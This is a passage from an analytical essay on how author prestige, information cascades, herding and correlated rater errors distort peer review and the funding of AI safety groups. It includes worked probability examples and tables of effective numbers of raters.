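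Most of the link between prestige and ratings also appears among blind papers. When prestige is averaged across all authors, ratings rise by 0.45 points from the bottom tier to the top among blind papers and by 0.64 among open ones. Prestigious institutions may produce better papers, though reviewers may also have guessed who wrote some of the blind ones.

Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so the two groups aren't comparable the way randomly chosen groups would be. Those who posted early came from higher-ranked universities on average. If researchers at famous institutions are also especially likely to post their strongest papers early, the open slope will be steeper even if no reviewer sees a preprint.

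For this reason Zhao and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on the effect of reputation. That seems right for the average effect of posting a preprint, but not for the effect of seeing a name, because many reviewers of "open" papers won't have seen one. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) cites figures from NeurIPS 2019, another large machine learning conference. Authors had posted over half of the submitted papers online, but only 21% of those had at least one reviewer who had seen the paper there. The average difference could therefore be small even if the effect on the few reviewers who knew the name was larger.

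Zhao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five AI models rated the same 600 ICLR papers, first with no description of the author and then with three different descriptions. The lowest-status description was of a less established researcher with few publications, and the highest was of a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Changing the description from the lowest to the highest raised the rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in every model except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

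The simulation separates the name from the work, but it measures how AI models react to a blunt description, and people may react differently. Its results are also a little inconsistent. The average gap between the highest and lowest descriptions is 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another, though both should reflect the same default setting. *Science Utopia?* (2026), a different simulation with AI reviewers, found that revealing author information raised scores by only 0.055 points on average.

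### Decisions on borderline papers

When the reviewers' scores don't settle whether ICLR should accept a paper, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined 10,416 papers with borderline scores from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. The gap was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint and 0.2 among those without, as one would expect if area chairs were influenced by names they had seen.

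The same team ran a stricter check, a *permutation test*, which weakens this result. They shuffled thousands of times which papers were labelled as having a top-25 author, and counted how often the shuffled labels produced a gap as large as the real one. This happened 67% of the time in one part of the data and 20% in the other, so chance could easily explain both gaps. The lower p-values came from a method that needs many separate groups of papers to be reliable, and this study had only seven, one for each year.

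Ibrahim and colleagues had planned in advance to repeat the analysis on ICLR 2026, where the gap was 2.8 points and shuffled labels matched it only 3.3% of the time. This is their best evidence that the gap is real, but it comes from a single year and the same set of submissions that Zhao and colleagues used. The cut-off also matters, because the gap nearly disappeared in the 2019–2025 data when they compared the top ten institutions with all the others.

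Area chairs may also have had good reason to use the names. If they had been holding papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, those papers should have gone on to do better than others with the same scores, but they didn't.

### Why the premium matters most for middling work

A premium changes a yes-or-no decision only when the work would otherwise have fallen just short. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average rating of at least 5.5, and a famous name adds 0.2. The name changes the decision only for papers that deserve between 5.3 and 5.5. But ratings tend to cluster in the middle, so even a small premium can change the decision on a fair number of papers.

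An odds multiplier changes a probability more when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0% or 100%. Multiplying the odds of a favourable review by 2.10 raises a 2% chance to 4%, a 50% chance to 68%, and a 95% chance to 98%.

In the ICLR 2026 data, the advantage of more prestigious papers was largest around the middle ratings. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much one step up in prestige raised a paper's chance of reaching a given average rating. For open papers, with prestige measured by the most prestigious author, the increase was 0.2 percentage points for a rating of 2, 2.5 points for 4.5 and 0.3 points for 7. These figures include any real difference in quality. The increase for blind papers followed a similar pattern but peaked at a slightly lower rating.

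Reviewers may also rely more on a name when the work leaves them undecided. The hump doesn't prove this, because an equal boost to every paper's rating would also produce one. Testing which explanation is right would take an experiment like Huber and colleagues' but with several papers, ranging from clearly bad to clearly good.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund awards sums of money instead of accepting or rejecting applications, but its method also has a threshold. In the earlier invented example, the recommender stopped funding Alpha and Beta when the next dollar to either was worth 4 points. Suppose a third group, Gamma, applies, and she values its first dollar at 3.5 points, so it gets nothing. If its founder's fame raises that value by one point, to 4.5, Gamma gets a grant. The same extra point for Alpha would only make an existing grant somewhat larger.

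### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of these experiments can be roughly compared using odds multipliers. Tomkins and colleagues calculate them for several earlier studies, including one by Okike and colleagues and one by Rebecca Blank. Okike and colleagues sent reviewers an invented paper on communication in the operating room, either with no authors or under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to review with or without names. For the Nobel laureate, the figure below is the odds of avoiding a "reject" with Smith's name divided by the odds with no name.

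| Name that reviewers saw | Work | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | one finance paper | 3.2 |
| Two past presidents of a surgeons' academy | one invented orthopaedics paper | 3.1 |
| Top company | 500 computer science papers | 2.1 |
| Famous author | the same 500 papers | 1.6 |
| Top-50 university | the same 500 papers | 1.6 |
| Top-50 institution | 1,498 economics papers | 1.0 |

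The largest effects come from the most famous names. A Nobel Prize is a far stronger signal than three earlier papers at the same conference, and both are more informative about an individual author than a university's name is. The two largest figures also come from experiments that each used a single paper. When no name was shown, reviewers of the finance paper were split almost evenly on whether to reject it, which left plenty of room for a name to change their ratings.

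*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against a large effect of institutions. The researchers asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a research abstract and varied only the author's university and country. Any plausible effect on the overall score was within about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. This counts against the assumption that people with little to read will rely on whatever name they can see. But the ratings had no consequences, and the researchers accept that the effect might be larger when reviewers have more at stake.

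When reviewers learn the authors' names may also matter. Shah studied a theoretical computer science conference with 235 papers, where reviewers saw the names only after submitting a first review. They could then change their scores, but did so in only 32 of the 451 reviews that Shah analysed, and the changes had no detectable link to the rank of the authors' institutions. Names may influence reviewers mostly while they are still forming an opinion. People may also be reluctant to revise a score they have already written down, especially when they know, as these reviewers did, that someone will study their revisions.

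Finally, the studies differ in how certain it is that reviewers saw the name. Huber and colleagues printed it on the paper. Reviewers at ICLR 2017 could see it too, but the comparisons of ICLR papers with and without a preprint rest on the assumption that the preprint revealed it. Many reviewers won't have seen the preprint, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a name that every reviewer sees.

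### From papers to AI safety groups

Raters of AI safety groups usually know from the start whose application they are reading, as Huber and colleagues' reviewers did when they saw Smith's name. The experiments make it likely that a very well-known founder gets higher scores, both overall and on specific criteria, than an unknown one would for the same proposal. They also suggest that a well-known name draws attention to an application before anyone scores it. A recommender with more than 200 applications has to choose which to study closely, much as conference reviewers choose which papers to bid for.

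The effect sizes from experiments on papers don't carry over to ratings of organisations. An editor can remove the name from a paper without changing the work, but a grant pays for work that a particular team has yet to do. The founder's ability is part of what the donor is paying for, so even a perfect rater would sometimes change a score on learning the founder's name. In the experiments with a single paper, any effect of the name is a premium by definition. To measure the premium for an organisation, someone would first have to work out how much of the name's effect is a fair inference from the founder's record.

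Most of the studies also come from much larger fields than AI safety. The ICLR 2026 papers that received a final decision had over 49,000 distinct authors, so few reviewers can have known more than a tiny fraction of them. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac and colleagues, 2025) studied a smaller community by having reviewers judge 530 submissions to a conference on decision-making, both with and without names. The society that holds the conference has just over 1,800 members, according to Knowledgespeak's *Study examines equity in blinded versus unblinded peer review*. Papers with more senior co-authors did better when names were visible. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, though some of that difference came from inconsistency between reviewers.

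In AI safety, raters have often worked with the people they rate. That could shrink the premium, because raters who know someone firsthand have less need to go by reputation. They may also give higher ratings out of loyalty or gratitude, which Huber and colleagues had good reason to rule out in their experiment.

The company figure is the hardest to apply to AI safety. The top-company papers in Tomkins and colleagues' study had an author who worked at the company at the time, but people who found or join AI safety non-profits have often left a lab. A former employer may impress raters less than a current one. Having worked at a lab could even count against an applicant, since some people in AI safety think the labs are making the danger worse.

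## When do later raters add nothing to earlier ones?

Raters often know which funders have already backed a group. Earlier grants are evidence, since those funders presumably looked into the group. But if every funder relies on earlier decisions, a long list of backers may reflect only what the first one or two found. Economists call this an *information cascade*, in which later people follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence, so their judgments add no information.

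The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year. In these models, people can all settle on the wrong choice even though everyone reasons correctly and wants only to make the right one.

People in AI safety often use the term "information cascade" more loosely than economists do. LessWrong's *Information Cascades* page applies it whenever people update on one another's beliefs. For economists, there is a cascade only if the later person would have made the same choice whatever their own evidence had been.

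### Why the third funder ignores her own evidence

Suppose a new AI safety group is equally likely to be good or bad, and several funders decide in turn whether to fund it. Each funder first studies the group and forms an independent impression, which is right 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier funders' decisions, but not their reasons.

Ines decides first and has only her own impression to go on, so she funds the group if that impression is favourable. Suppose she funds it. Everyone after her can then infer that her impression was favourable.

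Omar decides second. If his impression is also favourable, he funds the group. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out hers and leaves a 50% chance that the group is good, so he tosses a coin.

Now suppose Omar funds it too, and Ruth is third. She can work out how likely two grants would be in each case:

- If the group is good, Ines funds it 70% of the time. Omar then funds it 85% of the time (the 70% when he likes it, plus half of the remaining 30%). Both grants happen with probability 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595.
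- If the group is bad, the corresponding figures are 30% and 65%, so both grants happen with probability 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195.

Before Ruth considers her own impression, the chance that the group is good is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75%. A good group would make an unfavourable impression on her 30% of the time, and a bad group 70% of the time. If her impression is unfavourable, she multiplies 0.595 by 0.3 and 0.195 by 0.7, which gives 0.179 and 0.137. The chance that the group is good is still 57%, so she should fund it despite her own evidence.

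Ruth would also fund the group if her impression were favourable, so nobody can tell from her grant what she found. The fourth funder knows this, so he has only the first two grants and his own impression to go on, as Ruth did. He does the same sum and funds the group too, as does every later funder up to the twentieth. After twenty grants, the chance that the group is good is still 75%, the same as after two.

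If Ines and Omar both refuse, everyone after them refuses too. If they make different decisions, their impressions cancel out and Ruth decides as if she were the first funder. This happens only 21% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has started after four decisions is about 4%.

The result can depend entirely on who decides first. Suppose two of the first four funders have favourable impressions of a group and two have unfavourable ones. All four will fund the group if the favourable two decide first, and all four will refuse if the unfavourable two do, although the evidence is the same.

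### How often everyone gets it wrong

If the group is bad, the first two funders both fund it with probability 0.195 and both refuse with probability 0.595. If they disagree, the process starts again. The chance of ending up in the wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. A good group has the same chance of being wrongly refused by everyone. If each impression is right with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

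The table compares this with the error rates of one funder who sees nobody else's decision and of a majority vote among 21 funders who decide independently.

| Each funder's impression is right | One funder alone is wrong | A late funder in the sequence is wrong | A majority of 21 independent funders is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 70% of the time | 30% | 25% | 3% |
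| 80% of the time | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |

If each funder's own impression is right 70% of the time, seeing every earlier decision reduces a late funder's risk of error by only about five percentage points. Even a majority vote of three independent funders would be wrong less often, at 22%. The 21 funders in the sequence together have enough evidence to be right 97% of the time, but their decisions don't reveal most of it. A late funder also gains least when impressions are least accurate, which is worrying for AI safety, where good evidence is scarce.

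The 25% chance of a wrong cascade depends partly on undecided funders tossing a coin. If they went with their own impression instead, Omar's decision would always reveal what he had found, and the chance would fall to about 16%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since 1992, describes a second decision-maker who slightly overrates his own judgment and so never tosses the coin. If Omar alone were like this and everyone knew it, the chance would fall to 19%.

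A slightly more accurate first funder can make later funders' decisions less accurate. Suppose Ines decides first and is right 71% of the time, everyone else is right 70% of the time, and they all know this. When Omar's impression conflicts with hers, it no longer quite cancels hers out, so he follows her, and so does everybody else. Every decision then depends on her evidence alone and is wrong 29% of the time. Late funders would gain from her extra accuracy only if she were right more than about 75% of the time.

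Later raters may defer to a respected person who speaks first, which is a reason to let that person speak last. Bikhchandani and colleagues recount that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority. Some courts today, including those of the US Navy, do something similar.

### What starts a cascade and what breaks one

A cascade can start only if people decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. If 21 funders write down their decisions before seeing anyone else's, there can't be a cascade, though they may still make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as having read the same forum posts.

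AI safety funders fit this condition fairly well, because one funder's grants are often public before another decides. But funders tend to announce grants and not refusals, so later funders see only part of the sequence. A group without a grant may have been turned down five times or never have applied. Employers face similar uncertainty about gaps in a CV, and in field experiments that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, they treated long unemployment as a sign that others had already rejected the applicant. Visible refusals can also start cascades. For example, patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

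The model also relies on people making coarse choices, such as yes or no, which hide how strong their evidence was. Suppose each funder instead announced a probability that the group was good. Ines would say 70%. Omar would then say 84% if his own impression was favourable and 50% if it wasn't. Ruth could work out from these numbers what both had found, and her own number would add information.

A slightly finer scale can reveal less, though. In one of the survey's examples, raters score something that is truly worth either 0 or 1, and their penalty is the square of the distance between their score and the truth. Each rater's own impression is right 70% of the time. If the only choices are 0 and 1, the first rater follows her impression, at an average penalty of 0.3. If she can also choose ½, the penalty for that score is always 0.25, so she chooses it whatever her impression. Later raters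 learn nothing from her score, so they choose ½ too.

With five evenly spaced options, the typical error in the score people settle on drops from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when impressions are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. Funding curves like those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can show small differences of opinion that are lost in a plain endorsement.

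Banerjee's model shows that fine-grained choices don't always prevent a cascade. In the model, people pick a point on a line and get a reward only if they pick exactly the right one. Someone who sees another person choose a point knows that it might be the right one, and gains nothing by picking a point slightly to one side. People can therefore all settle on the same wrong point even though they have infinitely many to choose from.

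In the model, later raters add nothing only if earlier raters' reasons are also hidden. If Omar told Ruth that he hadn't been impressed and had tossed a coin, she would know that his grant was no evidence in the group's favour. When everyone can see everyone else's evidence, it keeps accumulating, and people in the model eventually reach the right answer. SFF's recommenders can share their reasons when they talk, but donors see only the final sums.

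Someone with better information can break a cascade. Suppose a newcomer who is right 80% of the time joins after twenty grants and declines to fund the group. If the other funders know how accurate she is, their estimate of the chance that the group is good should fall from 75% to 43%, and the next funder should again go by his own impression. In AI safety, where nobody has a record of accuracy, the other funders may not be able to tell a newcomer who is better informed from one who merely disagrees.

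Public evidence can also break a cascade, even if it is weak. An unfavourable report that is only as accurate as one funder's impression lowers the chance that the group is good to 57%, which is low enough that the next funder will use her own judgment. If twenty funders had each independently judged the group to be good, one such report would hardly matter. A reputation that rests on a cascade can therefore collapse much faster than one would expect from the number of backers.

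Even the possibility that a group has changed can have the same effect. In the example, a funder should go back to her own impression if she thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the group is now entirely different, and as likely to be bad as good. A new director and a new research plan might be enough to raise the chance above that level.

### Do people really behave like this?

Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in the laboratory with a version of the same model. In such experiments, participants take turns guessing which of two possibilities is true and earn money for being right. Each has a private clue and can see the earlier guesses, but not the clues behind them.

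Other researchers have found cascades too. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and that version also produced substantial cascades. This matters to any funder who judges raters by how well they agree with other raters, which is tempting when nobody can observe whether a grant worked.

Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from copying others' mistakes. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) reports a version of the experiment with market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade, some of whom followed other people's wrong choices against their own clues.

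But people follow others less than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. To be right as often as possible, a participant should have abandoned her own clue as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1. When following others would have earned them more, most people stuck with their own clue and lost money.

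Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found the same bias in a milder form. They objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the clues from the data, although the participants had been told the true figures. Using the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, they found that people who should have followed others made the better choice 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People who should have trusted their own clue did so 92% of the time. People abandoned their own clue once the probability that it was wrong reached about 61% (odds of roughly 1.6 to 1).

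By either estimate, Ruth would probably have refused to fund the group, because the odds against her unfavourable impression were only 1.3 to 1. But if she had known that Omar always went with his own impression when undecided, his grant would have been stronger evidence. The odds would have been 2.3 to 1, and she would probably have funded the group too.

This stubbornness hurts the people who show it but helps those who come after them, because each stubborn decision still reveals something about the evidence behind it. Real cascades should therefore start later than in the model and rest on more evidence. But participants in these experiments know how accurate everyone's clues are. A funder who overestimates how much earlier funders knew could follow them too readily.

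### Early popularity of songs and comments

Outside the laboratory, good ratings may follow good ratings simply because the work is good. To rule out this explanation, researchers can change the earlier ratings without changing the work, or have several separate groups rate the same work from the start.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let the same music market develop several times from the start. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided at random among eight separate "worlds", and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

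In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered, measuring it by a song's popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. They describe the pattern as similar to an information cascade but not identical, since participants weren't making a single yes-or-no choice and could listen to a song before deciding.

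Some of today's prominent AI safety groups might be obscure if different groups had won the first grants, but nobody can rerun the last ten years of funding to find out which.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the download counts, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

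*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single false vote on a website where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some comments one false up-vote and others one false down-vote. The false up-vote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average.

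The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, explains that some readers followed the negative vote while others tried to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. If funders behave the same way, an undeserved early grant would do more lasting damage to the accuracy of ratings than undeserved early criticism. But funders can't correct a refusal they never hear about, whereas readers of a website can see a down-vote and object to it.

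These readers followed others even though anyone can read a comment and judge it in a few seconds. *Culling the herd* (2016), which reports an experiment on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that customers herd less when rating films if they can find independent information about quality, such as reviews and a film's reputation elsewhere. Raters of AI safety groups can't check a group's effect on the risk, so by this reasoning they should be more prone to herding than film viewers.

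### Published rankings and later reputation scores

Universities are a closer comparison with AI safety groups than songs are, because the raters are experts judging whole organisations. Some university rankings include a survey that asks academics to rate other institutions. Academics who have read last year's ranking may repeat it when they answer this year's survey.

*Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2010) examined the first three years of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* world rankings. Universities' positions in the first ranking influenced the reputation scores that academics later gave them. Positions in the second ranking had no detectable relation to changes in reputation in the third year.

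This could be a case of *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have already seen. Unlike the reasoning in a cascade, anchoring can happen even when the number contains no useful information. It would also explain why the first ranking mattered most, since academics already had a number in mind by the second year.

These were not randomised experiments, so academics and the ranking's compilers might instead have been responding to the same changes at the universities. Bowman and Bastedo also tested whether reputation was driving the rankings, and found that early reputation scores did not predict later changes in rank. This makes it more plausible that the rankings affected reputation, but it doesn't rule out every other cause.

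NORC (2025), a research organisation that reviewed international rankings, warns that reputation surveys can reinforce themselves because respondents may base their answers heavily or even entirely on earlier subjective ratings. A first ranking of AI safety groups could be especially influential, since many of the groups are too new to have an established reputation.

### When expert reviewers see one another's scores

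Experts who have examined the work closely can still be swayed by other raters' scores. In a randomised experiment, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) showed reviewers invented scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and the reviewers revised their own scores in response. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, describe this influence as strong.

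The scores were invented, so they contained no information about the work, and moving towards them could make a review more accurate only by luck. Still, the reviewers may have been reasonable to move, because a real colleague's score would have been evidence and they had no way of knowing that these were fake.

Stelmakh and colleagues ran an experiment at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to test whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion pulls the decision towards their own opinion. ICML reviewers write their reviews separately, then read one another's and discuss the paper. The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random 755 of these papers, and the most negative reviewer for the other 789. They then invited the reviewer at the opposite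 extreme to join in, so that the same kinds of people would take part in both groups.

Not everyone complied, but the requests had a large effect on who spoke first. The reviewers who opened the discussion had originally given the paper an average of 4.03 on a six-point scale in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group.

If reviewers herded towards the first speaker, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the positive group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the negative group, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more, so a positive first speaker is very unlikely to have helped much.

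The spread of reviewers' scores for a paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups. Reviewers moved towards the average of the original scores, not towards the first speaker's score, and papers' average scores barely changed.

The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues changed the scores reviewers saw. At ICML, reviewers in both groups saw real scores, and only the order of speaking differed between the groups. Everyone had already written a review and could read the others, so the first speaker had little new to reveal. The ICML trial therefore can't show what would happen if raters heard a colleague's opinion before forming their own, as they do in a cascade.

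Some earlier studies did find that the first speaker matters. Stelmakh and colleagues describe one from 1987 in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial private opinions did. But participants in that study chose when to speak. Those who spoke first may have been more confident or energetic, and might have persuaded the group even if they had spoken later.

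Greater agreement after a discussion isn't evidence of greater accuracy. Hofer and colleagues (2000) had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of medical care. Discussion made the reviewers in each pair agree more with each other, but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had brought the pairs closer to the truth, they should also have moved closer to one another.

A similar test in AI safety could have two panels rate the same applications without communicating with each other. If discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between the two, that agreement would give a donor little reason to trust either panel more.

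## How many independent opinions do twenty ratings contain?

Even without a cascade, raters can make the same mistakes. The *error correlation* (ρ) measures how much two raters' mistakes tend to go in the same direction, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The higher it is, the less information twenty ratings contain.

### How fast an average improves

Suppose each rating is a group's true quality plus an error, and each rater's errors average zero over many groups. The variance of a rater's errors is then their average squared value, which we assume is σ² for every rater. If the errors of every pair of raters have correlation ρ, the product of two raters' errors averages ρσ².

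The error in the average of *n* ratings is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. Squaring the sum gives *n* terms in which a rater's error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also gives *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which one rater's error multiplies another's, each worth ρσ² on average. Adding these up and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the error in the average:

σ² [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

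With *m* fully independent raters, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/*m*. The *effective number of raters* is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

| Raters asked | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | if ρ = 0.3 | if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| no limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of raters can't exceed 1/ρ, however many a donor asks, because the variance of their average rating never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.3, the first five raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and the next fifteen add only 0.7. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

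The Survival and Flourishing Fund's averaged recommender combines the curves of twelve people. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average would be as accurate as one from 5.7 independent recommenders. With a correlation of 0.5, that number would fall to 1.8.

Some pairs of raters share more error than others, but for a plain average of equally accurate raters, only the average ρ across all pairs matters. Suppose twenty raters form four groups of five, with identical errors within each group and unrelated errors between groups. The average ρ is then 0.21, and the formula gives an effective number of 4, one for each group.

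### Why agreement doesn't reveal the error correlation

A donor can't estimate ρ just from how well the raters agree, because their scores reflect true quality as well as their errors, and ρ describes only the errors.

Suppose the variance in one rater's scores has three unrelated parts: 1 from true quality, 1 from shared error and 2 from private error, for a total of 4. Any two raters share the first two parts, so their scores correlate at (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. That is higher than the 0.38 between blind reviewers in Tomkins and colleagues' conference experiment.

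Each rater's error has a variance of 3, of which 1 is shared, so the correlation between raters' errors, ρ, is 1/3 and twenty raters are worth 2.7 independent ones. Averaging twenty ratings cuts the private error variance from 2 to 0.1 but leaves the shared error variance at 1, so about 91% of the remaining error variance is shared. A single rater's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, the average of twenty at 0.69, and the average of infinitely many at 0.71.

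A donor might check this result by asking a second panel of twenty people from the same field. If the second panel had the same shared error as the first, the two panels' averages would correlate at 0.95. The donor would probably find that reassuring, even though true quality accounts for less than half of the variance in either panel's averages.

Other mixtures of quality and error would produce the same agreement:

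| Variance from quality | From shared error | From private error | Correlation between two raters | Effective number out of 20 | Correlation of the average with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.31 |

In all three cases the scores would be equally spread out and the raters would agree equally well, so the donor could not tell from the ratings whether the average was nearly perfect or nearly useless.

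Low agreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate a single rater can be. If two similar raters' scores correlate at 0.5, neither rater's scores can correlate with quality at more than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The actual correlation with quality could be far lower.

The Unjournal arranges evaluations of research relevant to global priorities. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) reports preliminary figures on how much its evaluators agree, based on 95 evaluations of 49 papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on overall scores was 0.52, which would put the ceiling for one evaluator at roughly 0.72. Agreement was 0.22 for research on catastrophic risks, the long-term future and forecasting, but that figure comes from only four papers.

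Reinstein warns that evaluators may agree because they share prejudices or have misread a paper in the same way, but still thinks that high agreement should increase confidence in the scores. That is reasonable for a donor with independent reason to think the evaluators share little prejudice. Without such a reason, high agreement shows only that the scores are not mostly individual evaluators' random errors.

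Researchers can check whether agreement goes with accuracy when they know the right answers. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts had estimated quantities whose true values were known or later became known. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. More agreement went with worse results on one measure of accuracy and, less clearly, with better results on another.

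Cooke notes that experts' forecasts will correlate because they are about the same thing. For example, everyone will give a large number for the volume of a volcanic eruption. A better measure is how much their errors correlate, which can be found by checking where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. The average correlation between experts' errors was 0.39. If the errors of twenty AI safety raters correlated that strongly, their ratings would be as informative as 2.4 independent ones. The comparison is loose because Cooke's experts were estimating measurable quantities.

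The same data show a limit of the formula, which assumes that errors have a stable variance. Some experts were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and when Cooke averaged the experts' best guesses, larger panels did not have smaller percentage errors. A ten-point scale prevents errors that large, but they could easily occur when raters estimate how many dollars it takes to reduce the risk by a given amount. One wild estimate could then dominate the average.

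A funder can also increase agreement without making the ratings better. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* warns that efforts to make judges more consistent can reduce their independence. Whether this does harm depends on whether the private errors shrink or become shared. In the example with variances of 1, 1 and 2, if training helps raters misread fewer budgets and halves the private error, two raters correlate at 0.67, and the error variance of the average of twenty falls slightly, from 1.10 to 1.05. If the training instead teaches everyone the same mistaken rule of thumb, so that half the private error becomes shared, the correlation is even higher, at 0.75, but the error variance of the average nearly doubles, from 1.10 to 2.05.

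The better kind of training reduces the effective number of raters from 2.7 to 1.9, because shared error makes up more of the remaining error. The effective number measures how much the raters' errors overlap, so it can fall while their average rating becomes more accurate.

### Where shared errors come from

Some shared error comes from the way a funder collects ratings. If every rater reads the same application and it leaves out a failed project, they will all overrate the group. The same can happen if three raters call the same reference and that person is a friend of the founder.

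Raters can also share errors before the application arrives. Those who learned about AI safety from the same courses, forum and senior colleagues may share a mistaken view of which research reduces the risk, and will then overrate every group that does that kind of research. They may also admire the same founder, in which case they could all be too generous even if they read different documents and call different references.

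Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model to find out which of these sources matters most. In the model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of several *cues*, or pieces of evidence, plus random error. Experts can agree because they weight the cues similarly or because the cues are correlated. In most realistic cases, the correlation between the cues matters more.

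In AI safety, the cues might be a group's past grants and its public endorsements. Suppose one rater looks only at grants and another only at endorsements. If the two cues correlate at 0.7, the raters' opinions will correlate at up to 0.7, even though the two raters share no evidence. If each rater instead uses both cues, one giving two-thirds of the weight to grants and the other two-thirds to endorsements, their opinions will correlate at up to 0.96. Raters who disagree about what matters can therefore still agree about which groups are best. If both cues mostly reflect the founder's fame, the raters will also share whatever error that fame introduces.

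To test the model, Broomell and Budescu asked 16 fantasy baseball players to value professional players from four or five statistics, with the names removed. They split the participants into four groups and gave each a different set of statistics. The average correlation between participants' valuations ranged from 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related to 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely related. The model's predictions were within 0.08 of the observed average correlations.

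The players' true values were known, so we can estimate how much of this agreement was shared error. Each participant's valuations correlated with the true values at 0.66 on average. If participants' errors had been unrelated, the valuations of two such participants would have correlated at only 0.66 × 0.66, or 0.44. If accuracy was similar in all four groups, the observed correlations imply that ρ was between about 0.3 and 0.8. Twenty participants would then have been worth at most about three independent ones, even though they saw no names that could have influenced them. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that relying on the same few pieces of evidence can produce a lot of shared error.

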